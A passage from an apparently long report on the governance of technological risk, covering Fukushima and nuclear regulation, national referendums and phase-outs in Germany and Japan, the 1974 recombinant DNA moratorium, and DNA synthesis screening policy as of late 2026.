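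Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, so a cap cannot explain the company's delay. But the law required only ¥120 billion of cover, and TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.5 trillion, so TEPCO could not pay for most of the loss. The state lent it the money for compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

The 2002 panel had estimated a chance of about 6% in 30 years, or 0.2% a year, of such an earthquake off any one stretch of the coast. Taken at face value, that meant an expected annual loss of nearly ¥50 billion for the country and about ¥7 billion for TEPCO's shareholders. Defences costing tens of billions of yen would have paid for themselves within a year or two for the country, and perhaps within a decade for the shareholders. TEPCO had less incentive to build them because it was judgment-proof, but its managers also doubted the estimate. Japanese courts have disagreed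 about whether the managers should have acted on it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, and in 2025 a higher court overturned the order.

Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima disaster either. TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl. The association's reviews dealt mainly with how people ran a plant, and much less with whether its design could withstand a flood.

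Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1993, for example, officials on a separate safety commission asked the power companies to supply reasons why plants did not need to prepare for a long power loss. The agency also learned of the precautions American plants took against such a loss after the September 2001 attacks, but did not tell Japanese operators about them.

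Japan replaced the agency with an independent authority in September 2012, and several other countries decided to phase out nuclear power altogether.

The United States separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power in 1975, when the NRC took over safety from an agency that had done both. The NRC has still been too lenient at times. POGO, a watchdog group, accused it in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) of closing the issue of unreliable emergency generators without imposing new requirements, even though generator failure had brought a Georgia plant within hours of a meltdown in 1990.

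In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to make the Davis-Besse plant shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February 2002. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. INPO's inspections had also missed the problem, and in 2003 it began special reviews to look for such leaks.

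### Has regulation gone too far?

Nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. At that rate, 10% more nuclear power would have prevented about 180,000 more deaths, which is higher than most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll. If safety rules kept reactors from replacing coal plants, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

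Extra safety equipment can also create hazards because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant, as Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation*. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, also criticizes INPO, which he calls a monopoly controlled by the big utilities. He says it ignores cost and the harm from other sources of electricity.

Regulation's share of the blame for the shortage of reactors is less clear. American utilities had already cancelled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) links about a third of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements, which leaves most of the increase to other causes, such as falling productivity on building sites.

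In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners. The resulting changes have come quickly:

- In June 2026 the NRC capped the fees it charges applicants, according to ANS's *NRC news*.
- In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as perhaps the most consequential in a generation.
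- In September it proposed further changes that would also cover existing plants, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).
- In October the NRC made it easier for companies to rely on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors. This was the first major change to reactor rules finalised under the order, according to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*.
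- In November it restricted its independent safety committee to new designs and other important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

Faster reviews could save a great deal of money and prevent a great deal of pollution, but they may also make reactors less safe. If the pattern in *Uranium Triangle* still held, halving the length of a review would mean about a third more reportable events. That is a rough guide to safety, since the pattern comes from reactors licensed decades ago and most reportable events are minor. Looser radiation limits may make little difference to existing plants, which have no trouble meeting the current ones, according to the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed.

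Some developers are avoiding NRC licensing for their first reactors by seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power. The same executive said that INPO's role at these reactors was unclear, and that INPO had little contact with many of the companies designing the smallest ones. An accident at one of those reactors could damage the reputation of every INPO member.

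## Public votes and political decisions on nuclear power

Regulators decide how safe a reactor must be. In several countries, voters have decided whether to have reactors at all.

Austria finished its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf near Vienna, in 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to start it but could not win over enough opposition members of parliament, so he called a referendum, according to hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history. The plant lost by about 30,000 votes and never ran. Other national votes followed:

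| Vote | Question | Result | Most recent major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Should the law allowing Zwentendorf to start take effect? | 50.5% no | Before Three Mile Island |
| Sweden, 23 March 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans? | 39.1% for a gradual phase-out with public ownership; 38.7% for closure within ten years; 18.9% for a gradual phase-out without public ownership | Three Mile Island, 1 year earlier |
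| Italy, 8 November 1987 | Repeal three provisions that favoured nuclear power? | 72–81% yes | Chernobyl, 18 months earlier |
| Italy, 12–13 June 2011 | Repeal the rules allowing new plants? | 94.1% yes | Fukushima, 3 months earlier |
| Taiwan, 23 August 2025 | Reopen the Maanshan plant if the regulator finds it safe? | 74% yes, but too few votes to pass | Fukushima, 14 years earlier |

Three of these votes came within 18 months of an accident, but accidents explain only part of the pattern. Sweden's parties agreed to a referendum soon after Three Mile Island, but Italian campaigners had collected their signatures for the 2011 vote before Fukushima. The accident probably helped raise turnout to 54.8%, above the 50% needed for a valid result.

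Some electorates have also favoured nuclear power. In 2008, 91% of Lithuanian voters wanted to keep a plant with Chernobyl-type reactors open. *Direkte Demokratie und Atomenergie* (Rehmet, 2013), a list of nuclear votes from a group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that 61% of Bulgarian voters backed a new plant in 2013. Neither result was binding, because too few people voted. Taiwan's vote failed for a similar reason, as about 4.3 million people voted yes but the law required a quarter of the electorate, or roughly 5 million.

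These results are an imperfect measure of public opinion on nuclear power. Swedish voters had no option to keep nuclear power permanently, and both gradual plans let the number of working reactors double from six to twelve before the phase-out. Italians did not vote on closing existing plants in 1987, but Italy had closed them all by 1990. In Austria, Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the plant. But PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, cites a 1980 poll in which 52.5% still opposed the plant, so opposition to the plant itself probably also contributed to the result.

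### Germany's decision

Germany closed its reactors without a referendum. Rehmet counts five attempts by campaigners in two German states to force a vote on nuclear projects. None reached the ballot, mostly because nuclear power is a federal matter.

A centre-left German government passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, Merkel suspended the extension, and utilities soon shut the seven oldest reactors. Two weeks later the Greens won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed since 1953. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022.

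Little of this reflected new evidence about German plants. In May, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had reported that the plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

A government that responds to public opinion has more freedom than one carrying out a referendum result. The German parliament could set a separate closing date for each reactor, and it later approved about €2.4 billion in compensation for the owners. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, parliament kept the last three reactors running until April 2023. But voters never explicitly agreed to the policy, and their opinion changed. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that 81% favoured the phase-out in a 2015 survey. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% thought closing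 the last plants was wrong.

### What the German closures cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on 2010–2019 data from German power plants to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then predicted every plant's output with the reactors closed and with them running, and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

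Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study estimates the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 working paper by the same three researchers gave a higher figure of about $12 billion a year, including the cost of roughly 1,100 extra deaths annually. Those deaths made up more than 70% of the total, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per life. The total therefore depends heavily on the value placed on a life.

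The campaign group WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* puts the toll much higher, at 24,000 premature deaths in total. Its carbon figures imply about 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide, roughly what coal plants would have emitted by replacing nearly all the lost nuclear output. That is hard to reconcile with Jarvis and colleagues' finding that imports played a large role in replacing it.

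These estimates are compatible with the fall of about a third in German coal power between 2010 and 2019, because the studies compare actual coal use with what it would have been had the reactors stayed open. The phase-out may have encouraged people to build wind and solar farms sooner, and a model that ignored this would exaggerate the harm. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The European Union caps total carbon emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant fewer elsewhere. This weakens the estimate of climate damage, but air pollution accounts for most of the cost.

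Whether the closures were worthwhile depends on the accidents they may have prevented. By the end of 2017 Germany had closed ten reactors. At the world's past rate of one catastrophe per 10,000 reactor-years, ten reactors would have a 0.1% chance of one each year. The last column multiplies that chance by three possible costs:

| Cost of an accident | Basis | Expected loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
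| €150 billion | About what Japan expects to spend on Fukushima | €0.15 billion |
| €430 billion | A 2012 estimate by France's nuclear safety institute for a major accident | €0.43 billion |
| €5.8 trillion | The worst case in an older study by the same institute | €5.8 billion |

Only the last figure falls within the estimated cost of the phase-out, and it assumes that every accident is the worst one imaginable. This supports Jarvis and colleagues' conclusion that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to consider the phase-out worthwhile. Savings on nuclear waste would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

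### Cold winters in Japan

Operators shut down Japan's reactors one by one for routine inspections, and national and local authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, although Japan had held no referendum and passed no phase-out law. Utilities replaced the lost power by burning imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined whether higher prices led people to heat their homes less and die of cold. Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. Hokkaido got 44% of its electricity from reactors in 2010, and its household prices rose by 33% between January 2011 and December 2014. The study compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014, using an equation that in simplified form is:

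log M = Σ αᵢTᵢ + δ log P + Σ λᵢ(Tᵢ × log P) + other factors

M is the death rate, Tᵢ is the number of hours in each temperature band, and P is the electricity price two months earlier, because households respond only after seeing their bills. The α for freezing hours measures how deadly cold is, and the λ measures how much deadlier it becomes when electricity costs more. The other factors include differences between cities, years and seasons.

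A 10% price rise reduced electricity use by about 3%. In a version of the equation without prices, each hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A 10% price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to that effect. Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. These cities contain 28% of the population, so the national total would exceed 4,500 if the rest of the country were similar.

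*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 attributed to the accident in the 2021 paper, of which 1,232 were from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The official count of evacuation deaths has since passed 2,300.

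There are other reasons to doubt the size of the estimate. It attributes the whole price rise to the closures, but prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. The calculation uses an average price rise of 5.8%, which would cut electricity use by only about 1.5% according to the study's own winter estimate. So small a cut seems unlikely to have caused 19% of deaths from freezing weather, unless frail or poor people cut back far more than others. Sapporo also has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with around 40 in Tokyo, and many people there heat their homes with kerosene.

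Neidell and colleagues found similar results without the northern cities and after accounting for energy-saving campaigns. This is reassuring, though the data contain few freezing hours without those cities. Their death estimate also excludes deaths from the extra air pollution, so the full toll of the closures could be higher.

Closing the other reactors could only reduce the risk of future accidents, so that risk is the relevant comparison. At the world's past accident rate, Japan's roughly 50 reactors would have a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year. If each catastrophe caused 2,300 deaths, the average would be about 12 deaths a year, far below the study's estimate of 320 a year in the cities alone. In 2011, however, nobody had checked whether other plants shared Fukushima's weaknesses, so the true risk could have been much higher. A short closure for inspections is therefore easier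 to defend than one lasting years.

### The case for letting voters decide

Comparing average risks does not settle who may impose a risk on whom. People near a reactor could lose their homes without full compensation, so they have a strong claim to be asked first. But alternatives to nuclear power also impose risks without consent. After the Zwentendorf vote, Austrian utilities built a coal-fired plant at nearby Dürnrohr without a referendum. Air pollution also reaches other countries, whose citizens have no vote on its source.

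Voters also have reasons to distrust what operators tell them. Even voters who cannot check an engineer's calculations can reasonably consider whether the company has lied before. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records over many years, well before it delayed acting on its own tsunami estimate.

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries still have no permanent place to put spent fuel. Future generations cannot consent to looking after it. The waste problem is a better argument against building new plants than for closing old ones, which have already produced most of their waste.

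Estimates based on past accidents may also understate how bad the next one could be. In March 2011, Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which people as far as 250 km from Fukushima, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave. Most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, but with different winds the accident could have done far more damage.

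### How easily countries changed course

After Sweden's referendum, parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor. In 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace them. Sweden lifted its limit of ten reactors in 2024. By then only six were left, because owners had closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly for financial reasons.

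Several other countries have reconsidered their bans or phase-outs more recently. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. That August the Swiss government proposed allowing new plants, which voters had agreed to ban in 2017, and in October Italy's government approved a draft law to allow reactors again. Taiwan's voters had repealed the legal deadline for its phase-out in 2018, but the government kept to the schedule and closed the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. Six months later it said that reopening Maanshan was feasible, even though a referendum on doing so had failed.

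A nuclear phase-out is harder to reverse once the plants have been demolished. Japan kept many of its idle reactors in working order and had restarted 15 by early 2026, including one owned by TEPCO. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but demolition crews had already brought down the cooling towers of one large plant. Austria made its decision legally harder to reverse by adding a ban on nuclear power to its constitution in 1999.

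### Speed, accuracy and legitimacy

Democracies can act quickly on nuclear power once an accident catches the public's attention. Germany reversed its policy in less than four months. Austria, by contrast, voted six years after construction of its plant began, when it had already spent about €1.4 billion in today's money. A vote before construction would have avoided most of that loss, whichever side was right about the danger.

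Voters can also misunderstand the question. In February 1979 the Swiss rejected, by 51.2% to 48.8%, an initiative that would have given people near a proposed nuclear plant a veto. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, reports a survey in which about 15% of those who voted no thought they were voting against nuclear plants. If they had all voted yes, the initiative would have won about 56% of the vote. It would also have needed a majority of cantons, and some yes voters may have been confused too.

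People's views on nuclear power can change when they have more time to learn about it. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens to study whether to finish two partly built reactors, which the president had promised to cancel. Over about a month, support for finishing them rose from 37% to 60%, and the government accepted the result. Most of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

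A vote can influence the outcome even if it has no legal force. In 1996, 61% of voters in the Japanese town of Maki opposed a proposed nuclear plant. Rehmet reports that the national government said it would disregard the result, but the town refused to sell its land on the site, and the utility never built the plant.

In 1990, Swiss voters rejected a full phase-out of nuclear power but approved a ten-year halt to new plants. In 2003, after the halt had ended, they voted against renewing it and again rejected closing the existing reactors.

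## Genetic engineering and DNA synthesis

In 1974 molecular biologists called off some of their own experiments before genetic engineering had led to an accident, a product or a law, whereas voters judged nuclear plants that companies had already built or planned.

Recombinant DNA joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. To make it, researchers cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, then splice a foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Bacteria that take up the plasmid copy the foreign DNA along with their own. By 1974 researchers had put frog and fruit fly DNA into *E. coli* this way, and several groups planned to use DNA from viruses.

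In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al.) asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, so the new DNA might spread unpredictably.

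The letter's eleven signatories, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

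Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The nearest precedent found for Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed that most genetic engineering experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs, would stay on hold. The lawyers warned that a laboratory whose bacteria made someone ill could face a ruinous lawsuit, and this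 reportedly helped persuade some of the doubters.

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the letter. They set four levels of laboratory containment and banned some experiments. But they applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and the penalty for breaking them was the possible loss of that money. A company with no federal funding could ignore them. Britain went further in 1978 by requiring everyone, including companies, to notify the authorities before doing genetic engineering.

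### Why the pause held

Probably no more than a few dozen laboratories had the skills and materials for recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and many of the people running them knew one another. Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the most useful plasmids, asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to do the riskier experiments. A scientist who did those experiments anyway would also have had to publish the results to gain anything from them, so colleagues would have found out.

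Most of these laboratories depended on a few public funders, so a biologist who ignored the letter risked angering NIH in the United States or the Medical Research Council in Britain. The pause also lasted only about seven months, and scientists knew from the start that a meeting would reconsider it.

Little money was at stake in 1974 either. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, did not exist until April 1976. Some developers at frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown, but those companies are under far more commercial pressure than any biology laboratory was in 1974.

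Restraint became harder once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The next year a Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory because American rules required very strict containment for human DNA. By then Genentech and its partners had already succeeded with an insulin gene they had built chemically instead of taking it from human cells, so the strictest rules did not apply to them.

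The moratorium also could not restrain people who worked in secret. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was starting a large secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Berg's colleagues could not have detected or punished that work.

### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists at Asilomar had mostly settled the matter among themselves, but residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, demanded a say when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci questioned the scientists sharply, and some Harvard biologists testified against the university's plan. In July 1976 the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to suspend the riskier work for three months, and it later extended the suspension.

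The council then appointed a review board of eight residents, among them a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. They heard from both sides for about four months and concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February 1977.

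Like the South Korean panel on nuclear power, the Cambridge board shows that people without technical training can reach a workable decision if they have time to study the question. The ordinance also closed the gap in the federal guidelines by applying to everyone in the city, including companies. Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though probably more because of its universities than its laws.

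Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and the leading ones would have extended the NIH guidelines to private companies. None passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, and new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Companies therefore continued to follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

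### Was the danger real?

This history may show that restraint worked. Scientists identified a possible catastrophe early, stopped for a few months and resumed with precautions, and no known outbreak has come from the kind of recombinant DNA research they discussed. But the danger may never have been large. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon came to think the alarm was a mistake.

The lack of accidents fits both accounts, so experiments provide better evidence. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the gut. NIH had begun to relax its guidelines by 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

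The scientists of 1974 seem to have overestimated the danger of most of these experiments. The pause was still reasonable, because they could not have known this at the time and a seven-month delay did little harm. The stricter guidelines that followed did more harm by holding back cancer virus research for several years. They also slowed the mouse experiment that showed they were too strict, because it required a laboratory with the highest level of containment.

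NIH could correct this fairly easily because it had written the guidelines itself. A statute based on the fears of 1976 would have been harder to undo. The drawback of that flexibility was that the guidelines never bound private companies.

Some critics object more to the narrowness of the discussion than to the precautions. The organisers of the 1975 meeting left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and nearly everyone who could vote was a scientist with a stake in the research. The 50th anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, drew about 300 people, and its programme included weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms. Groups of participants issued separate appeals instead of a single set of recommendations.

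One of the subjects was mirror life. Most molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, and some biologists had hoped to build bacteria from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards that goal, warned that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria and said nobody should make them. As with recombinant DNA in 1974, there is no product on the market and only a few laboratories could attempt the work. But the scientists want this restraint to last indefinitely unless someone shows that mirror bacteria would be safe, which is much more to ask than the seven-month pause on recombinant DNA experiments.

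### DNA made to order

Genentech's chemists spent months making the insulin gene. Today a biologist can type a sequence into a website and receive the DNA by post. This saves laboratories time and has sped up vaccine development, but it also means that someone might obtain the genes of a dangerous virus without access to the virus itself. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the policy debate from 2002, when researchers in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

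The main safeguard is screening DNA orders, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommends for every supplier. A company compares each order with databases of genetic sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether to fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. It may report a suspicious order to the authorities.

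Some companies began screening orders in the early 2000s, though no law required it. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper system that left out the human experts. Critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers and to have an expert examine any worrying match. Pressure from within the industry raised the standard in this case, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care program attracted the heavier polluters.

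The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening seems much rarer among the many smaller suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it.

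### Why a careful firm can lose business

Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences is expensive because experts must investigate matches, many of which turn out to be harmless. As the price of DNA has fallen, screening has taken up a growing share of a supplier's costs. A company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. Nearly all customers are honest, and they notice no difference in the product. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that suppliers pay for screening while society as a whole benefits, which weakens the incentive to screen even for firms that believe in it.

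A DNA supplier can get into legal trouble for selling certain controlled sequences to the wrong person, but liability is not an adequate safeguard because no supplier could pay for the damage from a pandemic. American sales of synthetic DNA came to about $1.6 billion in 2024, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, more than 8,000 times as much.

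Screening that cost suppliers 5% of those sales, or $80 million a year, would be worth the money if it lowered the yearly chance of another pandemic that costly by 1 in 170,000. The 5% is invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in risk, especially as there has been no known attack with synthetic DNA. Sceptics also argue that few people have the practical skills to turn DNA into a working virus. But the required reduction is so small that they would have to be very confident to reject screening because of its cost.

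Like the American CFC producers, many of the larger companies want a rule that binds their competitors too. Epstein and colleagues write that the firms that formed an earlier industry group in 2006 wanted both to avoid badly designed laws and to have sound regulation in place before anything went wrong.

### A test of voluntary screening

In a test that MIT researchers published in 2024, about 95% of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus to a customer who should not have received them. Consortium members did hardly better than other companies. Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that obtaining such material was surprisingly easy.

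This single outside test showed that, after fifteen years of voluntary commitments, membership of the consortium was still a poor guide to whether a company would catch a determined buyer. Screening may still stop careless or poorly informed buyers. The fragments were not a virus, and the test does not show how many people could have made one from them.

### From guidance to conditions on funding

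In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. But the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing that provision.

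The same board recommended common screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update and would not need a new regulator. The government issued the guidance in 2010. Five years later, a study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found widespread compliance but noted that a condition on federal funding would give companies a strong incentive to comply.

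In October 2023 new guidance from the US health department (HHS 2023) recommended broader screening, but compliance was still voluntary. That month President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. Under the resulting framework, scientists were to buy only from suppliers that declared they were following it, starting on 26 April 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, and on 5 May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the deadline passed without a replacement. It was unclear which standards applied. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

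Almost 20 years therefore passed between the advisory board's proposal and a funding condition with outside verification. Some of that time was useful. In 2010 officials did not think it technically possible to compile a reliable list of dangerous sequences beyond those from germs the law already controlled. Since then researchers have developed free screening software, including a system that keeps customers' orders confidential. But the government could have required scientists to use suppliers that met the basic 2010 standard, which many companies were already following, and officials learned little by delaying that requirement.

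### The rules in December 2026

The new American policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's laboratory. To gain approval, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework had relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations.

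Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. However, the requirements are being phased in and will not all apply until October 2027.

| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must comply |
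|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued in November 2026; in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Not passed | Nobody yet |
| Britain | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Published, but voluntary | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Under consideration; adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; it would cover all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

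No law in any of these places yet requires every supplier to screen its orders. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) found that no country had such a law at the time. The EU proposal would be the strictest measure in the table, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). A New Zealand bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

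The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25% of the country's research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that want federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and the size of the American market gives foreign companies a reason to do the same. But a supplier with only privately funded customers still saves money by not screening.

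The policy also depends heavily on NIST, which must write the standards and test the screening systems with no guarantee of extra money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the funds in time. That doubt should be taken seriously because the offshore drilling regulator lacked expertise before Deepwater Horizon.

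Lawmakers disagree about how to go further. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the Senate bill in the table, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for private suppliers as well. A rival House bill would support only voluntary standards. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, from the House Science Committee, presents these standards as a way to strengthen security "without regulation".

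A binding law could protect large companies from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously, but AEI finds the argument largely unpersuasive, since the market has many competing firms and cheap screening tools are available. Free software removes much of the cost of checking sequences, but a small company would still have to pay someone to investigate the matches.

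In GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, a group of biologists, AI developers and policy experts asked legislators to make screening compulsory. They argued that progress in AI had made an old problem more urgent. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills in the table and pass the result early in its next term. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

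## Climate change

The slow progress on DNA screening may have done no harm yet, but waiting to cut carbon dioxide emissions does some harm every year.

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. People have already warmed the planet by nearly 1.4°C, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that warming would exceed 1.5°C, at least for some decades, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

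### Why delay compounds

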